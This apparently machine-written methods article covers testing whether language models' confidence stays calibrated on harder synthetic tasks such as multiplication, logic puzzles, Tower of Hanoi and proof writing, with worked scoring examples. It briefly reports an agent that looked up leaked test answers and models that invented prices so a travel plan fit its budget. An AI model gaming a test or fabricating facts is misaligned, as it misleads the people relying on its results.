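# Testing whether AI confidence stays calibrated on harder questions, using synthetic tasks with known answers

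## What the test is for and the terms it uses

A language model can attach a probability to each answer it gives, called its *confidence* that the answer is correct. For example, it may multiply two large numbers and report 90% confidence in the result. Researchers get this probability from the model's words, from the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text as it writes, or from some other measure. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. A user can then use the confidence to decide whether to act on an answer or look for a second opinion.

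Measuring calibration requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong. But a model's stated confidence is most useful when nobody can check the answer, as with a forecast or a proposed solution to an open problem. If a model puts 90% on such an answer, the only evidence about whether to trust that figure comes from other questions, which people could check and which are usually easier. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found overconfidence greatest on the difficult tests and underconfidence on the easy ones. A user who knew only the easy results would therefore expect underconfidence on the hard questions, where the models were in fact overconfident.

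Researchers can use synthetic tasks to test whether an AI's confidence stays calibrated on harder questions. In a *synthetic task*, a program writes the questions and can compute or check the answers. Examples include long multiplication and executing a short piece of code. The program has a *difficulty setting*, such as the number of digits, and all the questions it writes at one value of that setting form a *level*.

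An experimenter can then pretend that the answers above some difficulty level are unknown. Suppose a model works multiplication problems with two to twelve digits and gives its confidence in each answer. The experimenter looks only at the results for two to six digits and writes down a prediction of how confidence will compare with accuracy from seven digits up, perhaps by assuming that nothing changes or by fitting a curve. The experimenter then scores the prediction against the hidden results. Making this prediction is called *calibration extrapolation*, which means inferring calibration on unchecked questions from calibration on checked ones. When questions really can't be checked, the prediction can't be scored, but this test gives some idea of how wrong it could be.

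Most parts of the test come from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They wrote programs to generate 21 kinds of arithmetic question, with sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits, and tested whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, stayed calibrated when the questions changed. They were motivated partly by statements with no known ground truth, including open problems in science and mathematics. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which studied whether models answer correctly, is a precedent for hiding the upper levels. It used competition mathematics problems in five levels and supplied solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

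### Calibration and its scores, worked on ten answers

In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence *p* that it gives,

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

In real answers, confidence rarely matches accuracy exactly, and researchers use several scores to describe the mismatch. Ten invented answers are enough to calculate these scores by hand.

| Answer | Confidence *p* | Outcome *y* (1 right, 0 wrong) | *p* − *y* | (*p* − *y*)² |
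|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5 | 0.0 | 1.70 |

The *calibration gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Here mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap is zero, but only because two errors cancel. Of the answers given with 90% confidence, 80% are right, and of those given with 10% confidence, 20% are right.

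*Expected calibration error* (ECE) keeps such errors from cancelling out. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. For the ten answers this gives 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.1 − 0.2| = 0.1. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, which is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately. It also depends on the choice of bins, and putting all ten answers in a single bin would reduce it to zero. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and warned that the results are sensitive to that choice. Lin and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin.

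The *Brier score* is the mean of the last column, 1.70 / 10 = 0.17. Lower is better. Its main attraction is that a model cannot expect to improve it by misreporting. Suppose an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even when the stated confidence is exactly right, so a perfectly calibrated model can have a Brier score well above zero. The second term also varies with difficulty, which complicates comparisons between levels. It is 0.25 when the chance of success is one half and 0.09 when the chance is one tenth. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% confidence every time is calibrated and scores 0.1875 on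 average. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on 200 multiple-choice questions scored worse than that.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, equal confidence in 8, and lower confidence in one, AUROC is (16 + 0.5 × 8) / 25 = 0.8. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give about 0.5.

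A simple correction can fix calibration without changing discrimination. Changing every 90% to 80% and every 10% to 20% lowers ECE from 0.1 to zero and the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. AUROC stays at 0.8 because the order of the answers is the same. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes the same point about temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales a model's raw output scores before they become probabilities.

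A second model gives the same ten answers but states 50% confidence, its average accuracy, for each. Half of its answers are right, so its gap and its ECE are both zero, the best possible values. But its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust, since every pair is tied and AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.25 against 0.17 for the first model before any correction. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that calibration concerns how many events in a set will happen, not which ones. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes the same case among classifiers, where a program that returns the overall frequency of each class for any input is calibrated but has chance-level accuracy.

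A test with several difficulty levels can expose a model that always reports 50% confidence. If accuracy drops to 20% on longer numbers, the gap between confidence and accuracy is +0.3. But a model might have learned only the average success rate for each number of digits. It would be calibrated at every level, yet its confidence wouldn't help identify the mistakes within a level. Pooling the levels would hide this problem, because the model would be more confident on the easier levels, where more of its answers are right, and the pooled AUROC would be above 0.5.

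### Three inferences

Calibration is a property of a model on some set of questions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines it only relative to a distribution of cases, and points out that two calibrated forecasters may give different chances of rain for the same day. The same is true in the example with ten answers. After the correction, the first model puts 80% on answer 1 and the second puts 50% on it, and both are calibrated.

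A checked sample can reveal much about the population it came from. Höltgen derives a bound on the share of possible samples that would be misleading. If a model has a calibration gap of 20 percentage points over a whole population of questions, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 would show a gap below 5 points. The bound applies only if the sample looks like a random draw from that population. Six-digit problems are not a random draw from a population that includes twelve-digit ones, so the inference to harder questions needs other support. People often confuse three such inferences, and evidence for one may not support another.

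One inference is from easy to hard levels of a single task, where the difficulty setting changes but the wording, the rule and the form of the answer stay fixed. The hide-and-reveal test bears directly on this inference. Related work on correctness is mixed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, though the benefit may start to shrink once the gap in difficulty is large enough. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to stress methods of this kind and found none that reliably did well. But both studies concern training models to perform hard tasks, and a model that gets worse at a task could still lower its confidence to match.

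Switching from one synthetic task to another, such as from multiplication to executing code, changes the content and usually the difficulty too, so either change could cause a calibration failure. Lin and colleagues' experiments changed both, and one of their test sets was easier for GPT-3 than the questions it had trained on.

The largest step is from synthetic tasks to *natural questions*, which people ask because they want the answer. A model that has learned to lower its confidence as numbers get longer can't apply that to a history question, which may be hard because it depends on an obscure fact or is vaguely worded. Researchers can test this step on natural questions with known answers, but not on the questions that motivated the test, whose answers are unknown. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* acknowledges the same limit, since its experiments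 needed reliable human labels and its results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. Any claim about calibration on such questions has to assume that it holds when the subject changes and the difficulty rises at the same time.

### What "uncheckable" can mean

People call a question uncheckable for at least three reasons, and calibration fares differently under each.

Sometimes no human can check an answer, but a program can. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, too much for any person to digest, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The code is in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each logical step, and the checker accepted it. Human experts also vetted the theorem's wording, the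 first criterion listed in the joint statement of the Lean and Mathlib communities, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. Synthetic tasks divide the labour similarly. A person reads the short program that computes the answers, then relies on it for multiplications nobody would work out by hand. Confidence in such answers is easy to score. It is hard to score when neither a person nor a program can mark the answer, as with a claim about the contents of a lost manuscript.

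More often, no human has checked the answer yet. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 unsolved questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and reviewers have since confirmed a few of the models' answers. Lacking an answer key, they tested their automated checkers on a separate exam with known answers, which assumes that the results carry over to the unsolved questions. The delay is largely due to the amount of expert time that checking takes. When Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, graded 39 AI solutions to ten research problems in mathematics, they needed 30 expert referees, with at least two on every solution. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first believed its model's attempt at one problem from an earlier batch was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers'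 commentary and further analysis by others. That was the judgement of people at the company, and one reversal cannot show whether anybody is calibrated, but a few hundred such forecasts, recorded before the referees reported, could.

Both of these differ from a question the model has no means of answering. *ConfidenceBench* includes a category of such questions, for example about the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. The authors had verified the answers, so they could score the models' confidence in the ordinary way.

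Finally, a question may have no settled answer. Nie and colleagues screened out questions that were ill-defined or had no objective answer, and a calibration test has to do the same, because the formula needs an outcome that is either 1 or 0. The same work can raise both kinds of question. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematicians scrambling to assess both the correctness and the significance of hundreds of AI results. Correctness is a matter of fact that someone may eventually check. If a model puts 90% on a theorem being significant, there is nothing to compare the 90% with until someone replaces the question with one that has an outcome, such as whether other mathematicians will use the theorem in a published proof within five years.

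## Choosing tasks with computable answers and setting their difficulty

A task suits the hide-and-reveal test if a program can write and grade its questions at any difficulty level, and if models get more of them wrong as the level rises. Researchers have built many such tasks to measure accuracy, and an experimenter can also ask models for their confidence on any of them. The table shows the main kinds, with questions invented for illustration.

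| Task | A low level | A high level | How a program marks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 47 × 86 | 483,917 × 260,584 | Multiplies the numbers (4,042 and 126,101,027,528) |
| Knights and knaves | A says "B is a knave". B says "We are both knights". Who is what? | Eight people make statements about one another | Tries every combination (4 and 256 of them) |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move 3 disks (7 moves) | Move 10 disks (1,023 moves) | Plays the moves in a simulator |
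| Program execution | Halve a number if it is even; triple it and add 1 if it is odd. How many steps from 6 to 1? | The same from 3038 | Runs the program (8 and 154 steps) |
| Proof writing | From "p and q" and "if q then r", prove r | Prove a statement by nested cases from 30 premises, most of them irrelevant | Checks each line against the rules of logic |
| World with known probabilities | Did a worker hide a secret letter in this file name? The letter is d. | The letter is somewhere from a to h. | Calculates the exact probability (96% and 76%, if a suitable letter is in the right place) |

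### The main kinds of task

In arithmetic, the usual difficulty setting is the number of digits. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. Every model that worked without a code tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew. A hundred closely spaced levels suit this test because the experimenter can fit a curve to the lower ones and still have many left to predict.

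Puzzles offer more variety. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) is a library of more than 100 task generators, each with its own checker, for subjects from algebra and graph theory to games. Their difficulty settings include the number of nodes in a graph and the length of a word. In knights and knaves, a logic puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each extra person doubles the number of combinations to consider. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, with a third peg available, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

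In program execution tasks, the model is given some code and an input and must predict what the code will return. The best way to set the difficulty is by the number of steps the program runs, which a computer can count. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, used the Collatz sequence, the halving-and-tripling rule in the table, to get very long runs. They trained a small model to keep a running record of a program's variables, and it succeeded on some runs of up to about 14,000 steps.

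Proof writing is closer to research mathematics. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check or complete proofs in a very simple formal notation. Its checker ignores small notation slips and finds the first real error in the reasoning, so a model gets no credit for a true conclusion with a faulty argument. The tasks range from basic exercises to challenges that no model solves, but moving between them can change the kind of work as well as the difficulty. On one task, the authors also collected the models' confidence and found many models overconfident.

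### Irreducible uncertainty and the model's own mistakes

In all the tasks so far, the question gives enough information to determine the answer. A perfect reasoner would state 100% confidence every time, so any shortfall from 100% is the model's estimate of its own chance of making a mistake. The last row of the table is different because even a perfect reasoner would be unsure of the answer.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that simulate three small worlds: peer review, company defaults and a leak of secret information. In the leak simulation, an AI worker files reports under names that include 16 random letters. Half the time, the worker leaks a secret letter by writing it at a particular position among the 16. The model being tested reads a memo about one report and gives the probability that the worker leaked the letter.

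Suppose the memo narrows the secret letter down to *m* possibilities, and the letter at the crucial position is one of them. If the worker leaked the secret, the chance of seeing that particular letter was 1/*m*. If not, it was 1/26. Leaking and not leaking were equally likely beforehand, so

P(leak) = (1/*m*) / (1/*m* + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + *m*).

This gives 96% when the memo names the exact letter, 87% when it gives a range of four, and 76% when it gives a range of eight. At the highest level, even a perfect reasoner who answers "yes" will be wrong about one time in four, because of what statisticians call irreducible uncertainty. The other two worlds add a random adjustment that no memo reveals, so some uncertainty remains even when the memo lists every relevant fact.

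A model could handle one kind of uncertainty well and the other badly, for example by weighing the evidence in the memos correctly but failing to notice that it makes mistakes in long multiplication. A proposed proof of an open problem is like the multiplication, because the proof is either valid or not and the uncertainty is about whether its author made a mistake. Forecasting whether a company will default involves both kinds of uncertainty. Tasks with a settled answer therefore better represent most of the hard questions that motivate this test, and ProbabilityBench is a useful supplement for forecasts.

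ProbabilityBench doesn't completely isolate irreducible uncertainty. The memos never state the rule that decides the outcome, so in the main comparison models had to infer it from 25 examples and could get it wrong. The benchmark's levels also measure how much information is missing, not how hard the task is to learn. In the peer review and default worlds, the methods that Dai and colleagues trained on examples fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy at the level that hid the least information.

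### Answer keys, guessing and tools

A program that generates questions can write a question and then compute the answer, as with multiplication, or it can choose a solution and build the question around it. For example, it can pick the primes 83 and 97, multiply them, and ask for the factors of 8,051. Checking the reply takes one multiplication, however large the primes. Starting from a solution guarantees that every question has one, even when the question is too hard for any solver.

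When a generator builds a puzzle around a chosen solution, the puzzle may have other solutions too. If the statements in a knights-and-knaves puzzle also fit a second arrangement, a program that accepts only the chosen one will mark a correct answer wrong. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *NOLLI*, a set of 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean, by rejecting any puzzle without a unique answer. Another remedy is to accept every valid solution. *Think Fast* (2026) does this with a puzzle about moving three coloured balls between pegs in as few moves as possible. A program finds the minimum by searching through the possible positions, then accepts any legal solution of that length.

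The answer format determines how often a model can be right by luck. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models which of four options made a logical formula true. With 16 basic propositions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 100% to 73% to 35% as the depth of the formula rose from 4 to 8 to 12. Guessing would score 25% on these questions but almost zero on a twelve-digit product. With four options, a model that guesses while claiming 100% confidence is overconfident by only 75 points, so the number of options also limits how much overconfidence an experimenter can observe. It's safest to use open-ended answers and keep the same format at every level of difficulty.

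A reply should count as correct only if it gives one answer and that answer is exactly right. Bie and colleagues counted a reply as correct if any number in it was the right sum, so a reply that offered two different numbers could pass. That is reasonable for studying arithmetic, but a confidence level has to refer to one answer. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when one small model got a product wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. If the marking allowed a small tolerance, accuracy would rise sharply, and a model that had looked overconfident might look calibrated.

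A difficulty setting can stop working when the model has code tools. In Bie and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far more accurately when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying its output. Longer numbers then make the question little harder. Experimenters who want to test confidence in a model's own reasoning should turn tools off. If the model will have tools in real use, they can choose tasks that code does not make trivial, which was one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's requirements for ProofGrid. They also need to make sure the model can't access the answer key. When Dai and colleagues gave an agent access to the test answers, the programs it wrote often looked them up.

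Whether a model can write out its reasoning affects difficulty almost as much. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models fail at five digits. Models can solve harder problems with reasoning, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that they use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a single calculation. A curve measured with reasoning turned off therefore can't predict calibration with it turned on.

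### How a puzzle test went wrong

The best-known test of this kind shows how a badly designed level can mislead. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase:

- Tower of Hanoi, with more disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of *n* checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, in at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
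- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones.

They ran each model 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator. On all four puzzles, accuracy declined and then collapsed to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference.

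Critics soon argued that the collapse came from the design of the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made two main objections. The first was that Tower of Hanoi solutions become too long to write down. A 15-disk solution needs about 330,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens a move, but the models had a limit of 64,000. Some outputs even included a statement that the model was stopping to keep the answer short. The second objection was that River Crossing with a three-person boat has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

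The limit on output length explains little of the collapse. By Lawsen's own estimate, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, yet most models failed before nine. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that models went wrong early. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first error came at around move 40. If the models had only stopped early to save space, their moves should have been correct until they stopped. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the study concluded that tokens were not the main limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept each reply short by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves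 at a time, but it still struggled at about eight disks.

The objection about River Crossing is correct. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, but pointed out that models had already mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three.

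The same mistake would be worse in a test of calibration. If a level contains only impossible puzzles, accuracy is zero whatever the model does, and the calibration gap equals the model's mean confidence. A model that correctly replied, with 95% confidence, that there was no solution would count as overconfident by 95 points. Because the impossible puzzles were all at the large sizes, the result would look like overconfidence on hard questions. Cutting off answers at a length limit has a similar effect. Experimenters can avoid both problems by running a solver on every puzzle before using it, working out how many tokens the longest correct answer needs, and reporting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

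Another option is to ask for a shorter answer, but this can also remove the work. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves 15 disks, and they did very well in a few trials. But that program appears in many textbooks, and writing it doesn't require carrying out thousands of moves. A question such as "Which disk moves on move 156?" also has a shortcut. The last 1 in 10011100, the binary form of 156, is third from the right, so the answer is disk 3. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) keeps the work but limits the length by always using ten disks and asking only for the first *c* moves. It also supplies the algorithm and shuffles the disks' labels so that a memorised solution won't help. Accuracy still collapsed when *c* was large. For a calibration test, *c* is also a better setting than the number of disks, because each extra disk doubles the length of the solution,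 while *c* can rise one move at a time.

### More steps, harder steps and more search

Lawsen also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. In Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives the next move, while in Blocks World the player must choose among many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues' own results show that difficulty depends on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. The researchers doubted that search explained this, because an 11-move puzzle leaves little to search, and suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

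Whatever the explanation in that case, a difficulty setting can change at least three things, and each might affect confidence in its own way.

Making a task longer can add steps without making any of them harder. Malek and colleagues designed most of their settings this way, for example by lengthening a paragraph in which the model has to count words. They describe the longer versions as more tedious, not more difficult, and attribute many of the failures to small chances of error that accumulate over the steps. Because each step is easy, a model might remain confident in a long answer that is probably wrong. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found some evidence against this. When their trained model predicted the state of a program from one to ten lines ahead, both its accuracy and the probability it gave its predictions fell with distance. They took this as a sign of calibration, but it shows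 only that both fell, not that they matched.

A setting can instead make each step harder. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares ordinary arithmetic with arithmetic in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. The method is the same, but the multiplication tables are unfamiliar. This unfamiliarity might lower a model's confidence even on short problems that it gets right.

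Finally, a setting can increase the amount of search a task requires, as when a Sudoku grid starts with fewer numbers filled in. Unlike with multiplication, a model can often check the result of a search easily, for example by confirming that a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules. A model that checks should have confidence close to 100% when it finds a solution and close to zero when it doesn't. But models don't always check. On Malek and colleagues' travel-planning task, some models tried a few routes and declared the problem impossible, and others invented prices that made their route fit the budget.

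An experimenter who wants to predict results at the upper levels from the lower ones should change only one source of difficulty at a time. If the lower levels add steps and the upper ones add search, a prediction could fail because the kind of work changed. It also helps to run a second task whose difficulty setting works differently. If a forecasting method succeeds on long addition but fails on Sudoku, its success is weak evidence that it works for difficulty in general.

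### Nominal and measured difficulty

A question's nominal difficulty is the value of a setting, such as the number of digits, and its measured difficulty is how often models get it wrong. The two often don't match. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and a leftover group of one or two seems to make it misalign the numbers. Adding 60-digit numbers can therefore be easier than adding 59-digit ones. An experimenter who didn't know this might mistake the resulting zigzag in accuracy for a calibration failure. Using only lengths that are multiples of three would avoid the problem for this model.

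Malek and colleagues found a larger mismatch with 97 well-known puzzles that they edited to make trivial. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some thought. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Every model did worse on the edited versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the edited versions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79% to 18%. Many of the wrong answers repeated steps from the solution to the original.

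Choi and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by defining difficulty through accuracy from the start. They wanted a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, to solve about 75% of the easy puzzles of each type, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. For each type, they picked settings, generated 100 puzzles at each level and ran the model on them. They then adjusted the settings and tried again until its accuracy was within 10 points of each target. They reused the English settings for Korean versions of the same puzzles without retuning them. Final accuracy was within 10 points of the target for 72 of the 75 combinations of task and level.

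In 7 of the 15 puzzle types, the settings that achieved this did not increase the most obvious measure of size from easy to hard. Hard Sudoku used the same grid as easy Sudoku but started with 33 numbers filled in instead of 41. In a puzzle about Korean family terms, the chain of relations got shorter, from four or five links to two or three, yet accuracy fell from 77% to 31%. The hard version surrounded the chain with 112 lines of irrelevant dialogue instead of 15, and more often asked about close relatives whose titles differ subtly.

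Tuning on one batch of puzzles may stop at settings that hit the target partly by luck, because with 100 puzzles and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. Choi and colleagues checked this by generating fresh puzzles for eight of their tasks. All eight kept the order from easy to hard, and 20 of the 24 levels were still on target, with the rest at most 7 points outside. The order also held fairly well for other models. Excluding models that could solve almost nothing, accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard in 85% of model-task combinations. The accuracy percentages did not carry over, however. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 85% across all levels, compared with 52% for the reference model.

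This method needs two changes to work for a calibration test. The experimenter has to predict the results at the upper levels before seeing them, so somebody else should do the tuning, or the tuning should use a different model from the one being tested. Choi and colleagues also often changed several settings between levels, which is fine for ranking models but leaves no single quantity to plot a curve against. It is simpler to vary one setting, measure accuracy at each value with fresh questions, and use the reference model to make different tasks comparable.

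### Surface cues and matched pairs

A model that lowers its confidence only because the numbers get longer can look calibrated at every difficulty level, but many natural questions don't visibly show how hard they are. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line but took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

An experimenter can test whether a model relies on length with pairs of questions that look alike but differ in difficulty. Bolton and colleagues' multiplication data contain many such pairs. For example, 40 × 22 and 99 × 55 both multiply two two-digit numbers, but the first involves no carrying and the second involves carrying in three columns. The small models they tested were less accurate on problems with more carrying, at every size they could compare. The Collatz rule gives more extreme pairs, such as 3038, which takes 154 steps to reach 1, and 3072, which takes only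 17. The three-ball puzzle in *Think Fast* always has the same pegs and balls, but its shortest solution ranges from one move to seven.

For addition, the best pairs depend on the model. In Bie and colleagues' experiment, most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes occurred where a column added up to 9 or 10, near the threshold for carrying. Two 40-digit sums, one with many such columns and one with few, would therefore make a good pair for that model but a poor one for GPT-5, which more often misaligned the numbers.

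In some question pairs, the easier question should instead look harder. River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four looks much harder than with five pairs and a boat that holds three, but it was far easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similarly, 300,000,000 × 2 has more digits than 867 × 794 but is trivial to compute.

The analysis compares the change in confidence within pairs with the change in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easier questions right and 60% of the harder ones, and its mean confidence falls from 80% to 78%. Its calibration gap over the whole set would be only +4 points, even though its confidence fell by 2 points while its accuracy fell by 30.

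Cosmetic changes are a useful control because they should not change accuracy or confidence. Reasoning Gym has separate settings for features, such as variable names, that are not meant to affect difficulty. Experimenters should test that assumption, because on one of Malek and colleagues' logic tasks, o1's accuracy on the deepest formulas fell from 75% to 62% when random 20-character strings replaced single letters as names.

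### Finding levels where models still fail

The tests that challenged models in early 2025 may now be too easy. Stojanovski and colleagues found that o3-mini solved 63.5% of Reasoning Gym's tasks at the hard settings, and that its score on code tasks fell by 72 points between the easy and hard settings. By September 2025, *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reported that a fairly small model correctly predicted the output of short Python functions 94% of the time on CruxEval, a standard test. Experimenters who use program execution now need programs with much longer runs.

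More recent results suggest which difficulty levels to test. Without written reasoning, the useful range in multiplication is around four digits. With written reasoning, the leading models of 2025 still made errors on additions of up to 100 digits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi, in tests of models ranging from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score on NOLLI but solved only 46% of the puzzles about Korean family terms. Those puzzles depend partly on vocabulary, so failures may reflect gaps in knowledge more than in reasoning. ProofGrid's hardest tasks are a safer choice for strong models.

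Published thresholds go out of date with each new model, so a short pilot is the only reliable guide. An experimenter can keep doubling the difficulty setting until the model gets fewer than one answer in ten right, then fill in the levels between. Most levels should have a mix of right and wrong answers, because discrimination can't be calculated when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. A few levels where the model always fails are also worth including, since they show whether its confidence gets close to zero.

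## Eliciting confidence and scoring it at each level

Once the levels are set, the experimenter needs a probability from the model for every answer. There are four common ways to get one, called readouts. Suppose the question is 483 × 607 and the model correctly answers 293,181.

### Four readouts

| Readout | What the experimenter does | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
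| Stated percentage | Asks the model how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that 293,181 is correct | A short reply, or a long one if the model reasons first | Text only |
| Probability of "True" | Shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "True" as the next token | About one token, unless the model reasons first | Token probabilities |
| Sampled agreement | Asks the question ten times; if seven replies give 293,181, confidence is 70% | Ten full answers | Text only |
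| Probe | Records the model's internal activations when it has read the question, and feeds them to a small classifier trained on marked answers | Less than one token, after training | The model's weights |

Every chat model can state its confidence as a percentage, but the result depends heavily on how the request is worded. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small models on the same questions in three formats. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or chose between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The order of the questions by confidence differed greatly between formats, with a rank correlation of at most 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order.

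The models also rated their confidence at 90 or higher 13,121 times out of 15,000. At a confidence of *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. A model that is really 90% confident should therefore always answer, but these models passed on 27% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher. The largest had only 7 billion parameters, and bigger models may be more consistent. An experimenter should still choose the wording before the test and keep it the same at every level, because a change of prompt could otherwise look like a change in calibration.

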